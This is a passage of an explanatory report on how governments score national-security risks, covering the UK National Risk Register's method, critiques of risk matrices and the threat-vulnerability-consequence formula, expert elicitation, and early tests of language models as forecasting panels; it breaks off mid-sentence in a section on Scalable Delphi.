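# AI tools in national-security risk scoring and their oversight

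## What is a national-security risk score, and how is it made without AI?

A national-security risk score is a number or rank for how serious a government judges a danger to be. Governments use these scores to decide what to stockpile, which emergencies to rehearse, and whom or what to stop at a border. For decades officials have produced them with expert judgement, spreadsheets and hand-written rules. AI tools can now do parts of this work, such as estimating the odds of a pandemic and picking out suspicious freight.

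The term "national-security risk score" covers two very different activities. Scenario scoring rates a possible national emergency for likelihood and consequence. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government rates the consequences of a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic and its likelihood as between 5% and 25% over five years. Case scoring rates a person, shipment or transaction to decide whether it gets closer scrutiny. For example, US Customs and Border Protection runs the shipping data for incoming containers through its Automated Targeting System, and officers hold high-scoring containers to scan or open them.

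A scenario exercise covers about a hundred imagined events, most of which will not happen before the next edition, so officials rarely learn whether a score was right. A case-scoring system scores thousands or millions of real cases, and an inspection soon shows whether a flagged container held contraband, though nobody learns much about the containers that went through unopened. The two also differ in whom their mistakes harm. If a government scores a flood too low, it buys too few pumps and everyone on the flood plain is a little less safe, whereas a traveller whom a border system scores too high misses a flight and may never find out why.

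### One risk through the British assessment

The United Kingdom keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version of it, the National Risk Register. The newest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The guide does not define "linked", but it probably refers to variants of the same risk, since the chart has eight extra variants, counting entries such as tidal, river and surface-water flooding (53a, 53b and 53c). The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* counts seven new risks in this edition and describes the register as a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction. One of the seven, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, is a convenient example to follow, although the government publishes its method only in general terms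 and keeps the detailed assessments classified.

Officials first decide whether a risk belongs on the list. An earlier internal method paper by the UK government, which the country's Covid-19 Inquiry later made public, sets out the tests. A department that wants to add a risk writes a rationale and gives its sources. Broadly, it needs evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event will occur in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence that somebody intends it and could carry it out, and that the target is vulnerable. A cross-government steering group then asks whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry covers, whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and how its probable position would affect contingency planning. Officials want a representative set of scenarios rather than a complete list, so that preparing for the common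 consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, also prepares the country for emergencies that nobody listed.

Each risk has an owner, the department or agency responsible for assessing it. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without that convention, one department might score the mildest version of its risk and another the most extreme, and the two scores could not be compared on one chart. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, summarises the scenario for the water attack. An attacker gets into a water company's operational technology, the computer systems that run its physical equipment, and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer see or control its systems. A large population loses water and wastewater services,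 some people fall ill or die, and recovery could take several months.

The written scenario matters a great deal because every later number describes only that scenario. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness. After COVID-19, the government began using several varied scenarios instead of one. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment's methodology and, in *Building resilience*, included considering a range of scenarios among its principles for good practice.

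### Likelihood

The owner next estimates the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and the estimate comes from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, it is two years, because threats from people can change much faster. There is no long record of attacks on British water companies from which to calculate a frequency. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition explains that assessors instead weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage.

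That percentage falls into one of five bands, scored from 1 to 5: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and over 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before it, and the top band runs from a one-in-four chance to near certainty. British intelligence analysts, who use a yardstick to tie phrases to percentages, call a 5–25% chance "highly unlikely". The 2026 guide labels the same band "High" when it describes the pandemic risk. Both labels are defensible because nearly everything on the register is improbable, so a risk can be unlikely and still rank high among the others.

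### Consequence

For the other half of the score, the owner works through a Cabinet Office spreadsheet that groups specific kinds of harm under seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Most dimensions contain several indicators. Under human welfare, the earlier method paper lists deaths, casualties, evacuation, temporary shelter and the strain on services that handle the dead. Behaviour covers public perception and public outrage. Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 5 on a consequence scale, which has fixed levels tied to stated amounts of harm. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) prints three of these scales as examples.

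| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The first two casualty bands overlap in the original. The upper limit of level 1 is presumably a misprint for 16, because every other casualty limit is double the limit for deaths. Casualties include illness, injury and effects on mental health. From each level to the next, the number of deaths rises about fivefold, but the amount of money rises about tenfold.

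An aggregation rule then combines the seven dimension scores into one. The 2025 register states only that the government combines them. The 2026 guide adds that the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions drive the result, which sounds closer to taking the maximum than the mean. The choice of rule can matter as much as the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a water attack scores 4 for essential services, 3 for human welfare, 3 for the economy, 2 for behaviour, 1 for security, 1 for the environment and 0 for international order. The attack is "limited" if the rule takes the mean, which is 2, and "significant" if it takes the maximum, which is 4. A rule can also give each dimension a weight, which is how much it counts in the final score. If essential services carry half the total weight and the other six dimensions share the rest equally, the weighted mean is about 2.8,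 which rounds to "moderate". A reader who sees only the final score cannot recover the weights from it.

The published rating for the water attack is a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact. Infosecurity Magazine translated the impact rating into up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. These figures match level 3 in the table, which suggests that the 2026 edition kept the 2025 thresholds, at least at that level. Although 200 deaths would score 3 on the deaths dimension, an overall score of 3 need not mean 200 deaths, because it combines all seven dimensions. A scenario that killed ten people and left a city without water for a month might well get the same overall score.

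Another reason not to rely on the published score for the water attack is that it may well be the average for cyber attacks in general, with the score for water alone still classified. The UK government groups its most sensitive risks by theme and, as it explained in 2025, plots each group at the average of its members' scores. New entries for attacks on data centres and police systems have exactly the same rating as the water attack, and so does the single "cyber" group on the 2026 chart.

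A risk's score can change sharply between editions of the register. "Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" from any cause went from the lowest impact level in the 2025 register to the highest in 2026. The UK government says it raised the level because further analysis indicated much more significant effects on essential services than it had anticipated. The score for cyber attacks has also risen. ITPro reported in *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* that the 2020 register had treated them as a minor risk that would disrupt essential services for less than 12 hours.

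### Challenge, and a place on the matrix

Outside experts examine the scores before they are final. The earlier method paper names ten groups that review the risks that cut across most departments, including groups for cyber risks, human welfare, essential services, economics and behavioural science. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office added a group on the disproportionate effects of each scenario on vulnerable people. The reviewers come from industry, charities, universities and government, and the 2026 guide also mentions the local level. They refine the evidence, point out where it is uncertain and help to resolve inconsistencies, for instance where two departments have scored similar harm differently. The department remains responsible for the figures. In the water case, a cyber specialist might question how long a company would take to regain control of its systems, and a health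 specialist might question how many people would fall ill in the meantime.

Officials then place the risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The water attack lands in the fourth likelihood band and the third impact level. Each score also has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that might change it. On a risk's own page, lines extend from the plotted dot to show the uncertainty, which can be large. The new entry for a widespread digital outage has a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

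The matrix sorts risks for planners. In the earlier method paper, the government divided it into red, amber, yellow and green zones. A red risk was likely to need its own plan, while planners could prepare for many others by planning for the consequences they shared. The matrix is coarse partly because a planner choosing between a dedicated water-supply plan and a general one does not need to know whether the chance is 11% or 14%.

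The two time horizons, however, make risks on the grid harder to compare than they appear. If the yearly chance of an event stays constant, a likelihood score of 4 means roughly 2.5% to 13% a year for a cyber attack, which is scored over two years, but about 1% to 5.6% a year for a pandemic, which is scored over five. Risks in the same column can therefore differ more than twofold in yearly likelihood. Researchers have raised more general objections to matrices and to the expert judgements behind them, but the format has still spread. The UK Health Security Agency drew on the national assessment's techniques for its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025).

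### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

In the United States, homeland-security officials have often worked from a more compact recipe for terrorism and other deliberate attacks:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat usually means the probability that somebody attempts a given attack on a given target within a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if attempted, and consequence is the loss to expect if it succeeds. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss from that attack over that period.

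In an invented example, analysts put the chance of a serious attempt to attack a water treatment plant at 10% a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 30%, and the damage from a successful attack at £500 million. The risk is 0.10 × 0.30 × £500 million, or £15 million a year. If better network defences cut the chance of success to 15%, the risk falls to £7.5 million a year, so defences that cost £2 million a year look like good value. The formula is attractive because it lets analysts compare threats to a plant and an airport in the same unit, and see which of the three terms a given measure would change.

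The British method uses much the same ingredients as the American formula. It estimates likelihood from intent, capability and vulnerability, and the first two together correspond to threat in the American formula. The register then plots likelihood and consequence on separate axes instead of multiplying them, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance look different even when their expected losses are equal. The American formula can give both the same number. However, a finance ministry can use single numbers to divide a budget, which it cannot do with points on a grid.

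Multiplying the three terms also assumes that analysts can judge them separately, which is doubtful when the opponent is intelligent. An attacker who learns that one plant has strengthened its defences may turn to another, so a change in vulnerability can alter the threat. The formula also doesn't provide the 10%, which people have to estimate when there are few past cases.

### Asking experts in a structured way

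Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. Each expert gives their own figure, ideally before seeing anyone else's, whereas a British review panel looks for faults in figures that a department has already written.

The organiser first turns a worry into a question with a definite answer. For example, "How serious is the cyber threat to water?" might become "What is the probability that, within two years, a cyber attack leaves at least 100,000 people in England without mains water for more than a week?", because everybody can later agree on whether that happened. The organiser then recruits experts with different backgrounds, gives them all the same briefing, and often has them practise on questions whose answers are already known. Each expert gives a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons. The organiser combines the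 estimates only at the end.

Combining experts' estimates poses the same difficulty as combining the seven dimensions of impact. Suppose three experts give the attack a likelihood of 2%, 4% and 21%. The mean is 9%, which gives a likelihood score of 4 on the British scale. The median, the middle value, is 4%, which gives a 3. Other schemes weight the experts. In the method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft, experts first answer test questions from their own field, and those whose answers are both accurate and informative get more weight. If the three experts here had weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, in that order, the combined figure would be 4.5%, again a 3. The test questions are meant to reveal such things as whether the third expert is unreliable or is the only one who understands pumping stations.

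The Delphi method is the best-known form of elicitation. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and a facilitator sends everybody an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for them. The experts then revise or defend their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity is central to the method because it gives a junior analyst's argument the same standing as a professor's. In a meeting, the most senior or most talkative person can sway the group, and people dislike backing down in public from something they have just said.

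The Delphi method began as a national-security tool. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an early version for the US Air Force in the 1950s. They sent seven experts five questionnaires, about a week apart, asking them to estimate how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount.

A Delphi exercise today usually has two to four rounds and takes several weeks to several months, much of it spent waiting for replies and preparing the next questionnaire. The main demand is on people's time. An exercise with 20 experts and three rounds, each taking two hours per expert, uses 120 hours of expert time, not counting the facilitators' time. Running a separate exercise of that size for each of the 95 entries in the British register would take 11,400 hours, or roughly seven people working full time for a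 year. The government would also have to repeat the work as the risks changed, and it now reassesses them on a rolling basis. A tool that produced a reasoned estimate in minutes would be attractive even if it were somewhat worse than the panel.

### The AI terms

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Suppose a customs office adds 30 points to a container's score for a first-time shipper, 20 for an odd route, and 40 for a mismatch between declared and measured weight, and officers open any container that scores above 60. The three point values are called weights, and a person chose them. With machine learning, a developer supplies records of past inspections, and the program adjusts the weights until the scores separate, as well as possible, the containers that held contraband from those that did not.

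An official can still read the weights in a small system of this sort and argue about them. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can answer questions and give estimates with reasons. During training it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Engineers call these numbers weights too, but a large model has billions of them, and no single one represents anything as recognisable as an odd route. An analyst can ask such a model for the probability of an attack on the water supply and receive a percentage with a paragraph of reasoning, much as a human expert would answer a Delphi questionnaire.

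The percentage, whoever produced it, should be judged by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of 20 risks a 10% chance over five years, about two of them should happen. If none or seven happen, that is a reason to doubt the forecasts, though 20 cases are too few to settle much. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A customs system that gave every container the port's average rate of contraband would be perfectly calibrated but would not help inspectors choose which containers to open.

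## How reliable are the scales and expert scores that AI might replace?

An AI tool that scored national risks would only have to do better than the officials, spreadsheets and review panels that do the job now, and nobody can say exactly how good those are. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known criticism of the format, the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox pointed out that little research had rigorously checked whether matrices improve decisions. He relied on mathematics instead. His results hold whoever fills in the matrix, so the faults he found would remain if a language model supplied the estimates.

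### What a matrix does to the numbers

Cox measures a risk by multiplying its probability by its harm, and asks whether a matrix ranks risks in the same order. One problem, which he calls range compression, is that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating. On the British scales, a 6% chance of 41 deaths and a 24% chance of 200 deaths fall in the same cell, although the expected deaths are about 2.5 and 48. The top impact level has no ceiling, so an explosion that kills 1,100 people and a pandemic that kills 500,000 both score 5 for deaths. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

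A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose that over five years a flood has a 24% chance of killing 190 people and a factory explosion has a 6% chance of killing 210. Both have a likelihood score of 4. Counting only deaths, the flood's impact is "moderate" and the explosion's is "significant", so the explosion ranks higher. But the flood's expected toll is 45.6 deaths, compared with 12.6 for the explosion.

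This can also happen well away from the edges of the bands. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells a case from Cox and his colleagues that uses a US military safety standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably earn the highest frequency rating, but the weekly leak gets a higher severity rating, so it is rated a "high" risk and the hourly leak "medium".

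Risk matrices perform worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern in a national register. In a simple matrix, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each axis is split in the middle. A risk in the upper half of both is "high", a risk in the lower half of both is "low", and the rest are "medium". If every risk's probability equals 0.75 minus its severity, a risk with a severity of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65, which gives a product of 0.065 and a rating of "medium". A risk with a severity of 0.375 has a probability of 0.375, which gives a product of 0.14 and a rating of "low". Every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. Cox describes matrices in such cases as "worse than useless" because tossing a coin would produce a better ranking.

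Cox also worked out how far careful colouring can fix a risk matrix. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), goes through the proof. At minimum, every point in a red cell should represent a larger risk than every point in a green cell. A red cell and a green cell therefore cannot share an edge, and a third colour has to separate them. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a risk that is half as likely must do twice the harm to stay equal, but the edges of cells run vertically or horizontally. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, a curve of equal risk would cross it, and some points above the curve in the green cell would be larger risks than some points below the curve in the red cell.

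Cox also requires that a small rise in likelihood and harm never move a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks get the same colour as far as the grid allows. A three-by-three matrix can then have only one pattern, with red in the top right corner, green along the whole bottom row and left-hand column, and yellow everywhere else. On larger grids too, the lowest likelihood band must be green throughout, even for a catastrophe. This is partly justified because the band runs down almost to zero, but a minister may object to a reactor accident being coloured green.

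Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, examined how often these faults matter with real data. They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that donated blood can carry. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. Range compression was clear, with calculated risks in the "low" category differing by a factor of a thousand. But the matrix did not put any real infection in a higher category than one that posed a larger risk. The researchers produced that error only after they added four artificial points based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions without driving them. The test was small, and none of the twelve infections reached the "high" category.

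### When the attacker adapts

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) separately argues that this American formula leaves out correlations between its terms and that its scores cannot show where to spend money on defence.

An invented example shows why the correlations matter. Two plants each face a 10% chance of an attack this year, and a successful attack would do the same damage at either. The first plant's gate is open one day in ten. An attack is sure to succeed when the gate is open and sure to fail when it is shut, so the plant's average vulnerability is 10%. The second plant's vulnerability is always 30%. The formula gives the first plant a 1% chance of a successful attack and the second 3%. But an attacker who watches the first plant will wait until the gate is open, so the true chance there is 10%. The formula ranks the plants in the wrong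 order because it multiplies averages and ignores the attacker's ability to choose the day.

An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to a risk assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider an attacker who knows the defender's scores. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. The attacks that the experts ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might pick whichever attack the defender rated most likely to succeed, and a random ranking would then be as accurate as the experts'.

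Secrecy does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things that the defender does not know. In the main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, a conventional analysis predicts B, and the defender spends the whole budget protecting against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker chooses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of success.

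Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. If the attacker's research could not change the odds much, concentrating on B would be the better choice. The defender's best choice therefore depends on what the attacker can discover, which the formula does not include.

Barry Ezell and his colleagues, who had defended the formula as a useful first indicator, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know and that toy examples don't show how to analyse real cases. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but their examples don't show how often the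 formula misleads in practice, and in the one with two attacks the better plan saves only about 7% more lives. Cox prefers to model the contest itself. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, which still requires some idea of what the attacker wants, and then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage.

### The rule that combines the scores

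The impact levels from 1 to 5 are ranks, like finishing places in a race. They order harms by severity, but the gap between 1 and 2 need not equal the gap between 4 and 5. Krisper stresses that adding or multiplying ranks has no defined meaning, although risk assessors do it constantly. In an invented example using the seven British dimensions, scenario A scores 5 on one dimension and 1 on the other six, as a massacre with few wider effects might, while scenario B scores 3 on all seven.

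| Aggregation rule | Scenario A | Scenario B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5 | 3 | A |
| Mean of the levels | 1.57 | 3 | B |
| Mean of the harm, if each level is five times the one below | about 90 | 25 | A |

In the last row, the five levels are worth 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 units of harm. The seven scores in A add up to 631, and their mean is about 90. A ranks first if each level represents more than about 2.45 times the harm of the one below, and B ranks first if the steps are smaller, so the ranking can reverse without anyone changing their judgements about either scenario.

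The British scales rise so steeply that averaging the levels makes the gaps at the top look much too small. If officials use the harm itself instead, they have to compare deaths with pounds. They already do this implicitly whenever they count a 4 for deaths the same as a 4 for economic cost. Dividing the lower limit for economic cost by the lower limit for deaths gives about £1.1 million per death at level 2, £2.4 million at level 3, £5 million at level 4 and £10 million at level 5. The implied price of a life roughly doubles with each level, probably because somebody chose round numbers for the money.

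The UK government describes a rule in which the most severe consequences drive the score. This rule would probably put A first, because it keeps six mild scores from diluting one severe score. But if the rule is a strict maximum, a scenario that scores 5 on everything ranks no higher than A.

The Dutch national risk assessment is more open. Its published method scores each scenario on several impact criteria and combines the scores using explicit weights. Readers can therefore change a weight they disagree with and see whether the ranking changes, which they cannot do when the weights are hidden in a spreadsheet or an AI model. In the example above, if the dimension on which A scores 5 has a weight of *w* and the others share the rest, A's weighted mean is 1 + 4*w*, so A overtakes B only if *w* is more than half the total weight. With the fivefold scale, less than 4% is enough. Readers can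 therefore learn little from a published weight unless the government also publishes what each level is worth. Publishing the weights also does not make them correct, because how much a damaged forest should count against a damaged economy is a political question.

### What official reviewers found

The US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment in 2008. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the model's faults. One of the main faults was that the model gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were equipment failures, instead of treating terrorists as intelligent opponents. Brown and Cox both sat on the review committee, so its agreement with them is not independent support.

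In 2010, a second committee of the Council reviewed the department's risk analysis as a whole and was less critical of the formula. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as sound components but found serious deficiencies in how the department estimated and combined them. Apart from the work on natural disasters, it found no risk analysis at the department that was yet good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested the methods' validity and reliability. Natural disasters are easier to analyze because there are long records of them and, unlike attackers, they don't adapt to defenses.

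The Royal Academy of Engineering consulted more than 130 people who produced or used Britain's 2019 National Security Risk Assessment and found that they had little confidence in the likelihood scores for malicious risks. Relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario could also hide cumulative risk. A department might score one severe cyber attack and overlook a dozen milder ones that together were much more likely. Some users likened the exercise to "comparing apples and oranges". Secrecy also kept out people who could have challenged the figures, including responders on the ground.

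The Academy made 13 recommendations, including using a range of scenarios for each risk and giving likelihood less weight when setting priorities. Its most radical proposal was to replace likelihood on the matrix with preparedness, so that the chart would show how bad an event would be against how ready the country was for it. This would avoid guessing the odds of an attack, but a government with limited money still needs some idea of which emergencies are more likely. The Academy accepted that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards and for any risk where the country cannot build up its response quickly.

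The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its criticisms of the risk assessment included reliance on single scenarios and too little attention to prevention, to links between risks and to people's existing vulnerabilities. In the 2017 public risk register, the entry for pandemic influenza allowed for as many as 750,000 deaths, while a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases allowed for up to 100. COVID-19, an emerging infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Officials had foreseen a disaster of that size only from influenza. A better estimate of either entry's likelihood would not have corrected that mistake, and an AI tool that only scored the scenarios it was given would have repeated it.

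The government accepted much of this. In a progress report, the UK Government (2025) promised to review the assessment's methodology, starting late that year. The review would consider how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. The government had set up five expert advisory groups, with three more to come, and planned to trial red teams, which challenge a plan's assumptions. It had also begun work with the Academy on a pilot of the preparedness approach. But the 2026 register still plots reasonable worst-case scenarios by likelihood and impact.

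### The case for simple scales

Governments have reasons besides habit to keep using the scales, which give health and energy departments common terms for comparing an epidemic with a blackout and require each to write down what it expects to happen. The Academy argued that the process of developing scenarios should matter as much as the resulting numbers. A planner might learn in a meeting that hospitals have only a day's supply of water, which is useful to know even if the final score is wrong.

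Cox's own yardstick, frequency multiplied by severity, is also open to dispute. When Vatanpour and colleagues applied it, Epstein-Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried and which rarely causes serious illness, scored 90, while HIV scored 0.1. Few people running a blood service would accept that Epstein-Barr is 900 times as great a danger as HIV. Part of the problem is that the severity figures were rough judgements, with each level set at ten times the one below. Multiplying two shaky numbers produces a ranking that looks precise but may be no better than the matrix it is supposed to correct.

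Krisper, whose research group is developing its own quantitative tool, would drop risk matrices. Assessors would instead give numerical ranges for probabilities and losses, and a computer would use these to simulate many possible outcomes. This is plainly better where data exist, because the final result still shows the uncertainty. For an attack that has never happened, the ranges are still guesses, but later events can show that they were wrong, which is not possible with a rating of "moderate".

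The claim that matrices make risks easier to understand has less support than one might expect. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, using charts modelled on the British register. In the first, participants answered questions about two hypothetical flood risks, presented either on one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph. The matrices were not always better than the paragraph. Readers understood the grid better when its labels showed how steeply the scale rises, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The register's 2026 chart still numbers its levels from 1 to 5, although it prints the percentage bands beside the likelihood scores.

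### How far experts disagree

A common scale is useful only if people use it in roughly the same way. In 1951 American intelligence officials approved an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Although they had agreed on the wording, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

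Defining the terms on a scale helps less than one would hope. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by David Budescu and colleagues in which people interpreted verbal descriptions of probability very differently, even with guidelines on what the words meant. The post also cites Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement, who found that 75% of answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4. If national risk assessors also choose mostly 3s and 4s, most of their disagreements will be about a single step, which on the British likelihood scale is a factor of five. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of matrices.

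Their table of infections illustrates how such variation can arise. They rated syphilis, which antibiotics can cure, as more severe than hepatitis C. A liver specialist might well reverse the two, and moving hepatitis C up one level would multiply its calculated risk by ten.

Disagreement would matter less if the average expert were accurate. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts as evidence that experts' probabilities for such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. That is probably too low a standard for an AI tool. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, people did much better after he selected them for their record, trained them and put them in teams. A tool could therefore outperform a typical official but do worse than a good panel, so any claim that AI "beats the experts" depends on which experts took part and how the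 organisers combined their answers.

A forecasting system can also look accurate just by predicting that nothing will change. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a project of the US military research agency DARPA to predict political crises. The project's targets were 80% accuracy and 70% precision, which is the share of predicted crises that occur. Crude models came close to both using little more than whether a country was already in crisis, its population and whether it had mountains. A model that only projects the present forward misses every war that starts or ends. The equivalent for a national register would be to copy the previous edition's scores, and an AI tool should have to do better than that on the risks that changed.

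## How well can AI estimate the likelihood and consequences of national risks?

Language models can now forecast ordinary political and economic events about as well as skilled human forecasters, and in a few tests their estimates of cyber risk were close to those of expert panels. The evidence is much stronger for their estimates of likelihood than for their estimates of consequences, and hardly any of it covers the rare disasters listed in national risk registers. How much these gaps matter depends on how a government uses the models.

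### Jobs for an AI tool

Gathering evidence is the least risky job for AI because officials can check whatever a model finds against the original documents. For example, the department responsible for the risk of an attack on water systems needs reports of past intrusions, repair times and illness. *A Large Language Model-based Method for Standardizing Heterogeneous Risk Registers* (Marchetti, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to convert differently organised registers into a standard form, which could make it easier to compare a government's entries with a water company's.

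Using AI to propose scenarios is also fairly safe, because officials can easily discard bad suggestions. Missing a scenario can do serious harm, as it did in Britain, where the risk register allowed for a severe pandemic only from influenza. A model could draft twenty pandemic scenarios in an afternoon, but researchers do not seem to have tested whether such lists include the emergencies that human panels overlook.

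A model can also challenge a draft score, much as the British review groups do. If a department writes that a water company would recover in three months, the model can list reasons why recovery might take nine, and the department decides whether those reasons are sound. Alternatively, a government can use the model as a second panel that produces its own figures without access to the department's, and then investigate any large differences.

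Using AI to replace the human panel requires far stronger evidence than using it for the other jobs, because no human estimate would remain to compare with the model's. Some designs replace only part of the panel's work. In Nezih Mahmut Unal's framework for cyber risk, a language model interprets the evidence, but a fixed and transparent formula calculates the score. An official can check the formula, although the model may still have misread a report.

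*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) proposes a rule for when researchers may use a language model instead of experts. The researchers wanted to know whether a US federal agency's perceived ideology predicted mass layoffs there under the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), but experts who rated agencies after the layoffs began might have let the cuts influence their ratings. Three language models reproduced ratings that experts had given earlier, and the models' ratings also predicted which agencies DOGE targeted, even after the researchers controlled for staffing and budgets. The proposed rule requires a real-world reason to think that the quantity being rated matters, and experts must have been able to rate it before the shock but be unable to now. A sudden crisis might meet these conditions, but a routine edition of a risk register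 would not, because the government can still ask its experts.

### What governments have disclosed

Governments have published very little about using AI for any of these jobs in national risk assessment. Asked in a parliamentary question whether the next British register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government keeps all its risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk. This exchange was about the risks AI poses rather than its use in assessing risks.

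There is slightly more on intelligence work, which supplies some of the evidence for scoring deliberate attacks. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, spent seven months studying how British officials should communicate "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights wholly or partly from machine learning or language models. Holyrood magazine's coverage of the findings quoted Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, as saying that the country must continue to use AI to identify threats and emerging risks. That use sounds like gathering evidence and perhaps proposing scenarios.

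Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, has worked for the British government, but does not state the purpose of the work. No government appears to have published a national risk assessment in which a language model set the scores. Outsiders cannot tell whether any government has secretly used a model this way.

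### How Scalable Delphi works

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports the most detailed public test of a panel of language models. Lorenz and Fritz automated the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after reading an anonymous summary of the group's views. A person writes the question and collects the evidence, and language models do the rest.

The process starts with five personas, which are short descriptions of experts included in the model's instructions. For cyber risks, they are a defender with ten years' experience of monitoring networks, an antivirus laboratory analyst who takes malicious software apart, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated panelist receives the same question and evidence and, without seeing the others' answers, gives a best estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.

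Another instance of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower figures, and the points of agreement, without attributing views to particular panelists. Each panelist then reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they copied human studies. They then combined the estimates, using the mean for simple values and the median for skewed ones, where a single huge figure would distort the mean. When panelists gave low, middle and high values, Lorenz and Fritz pooled them using Cooke's method with equal weight for every panelist.

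In symbols, the estimate of panelist *j* in round *r* is

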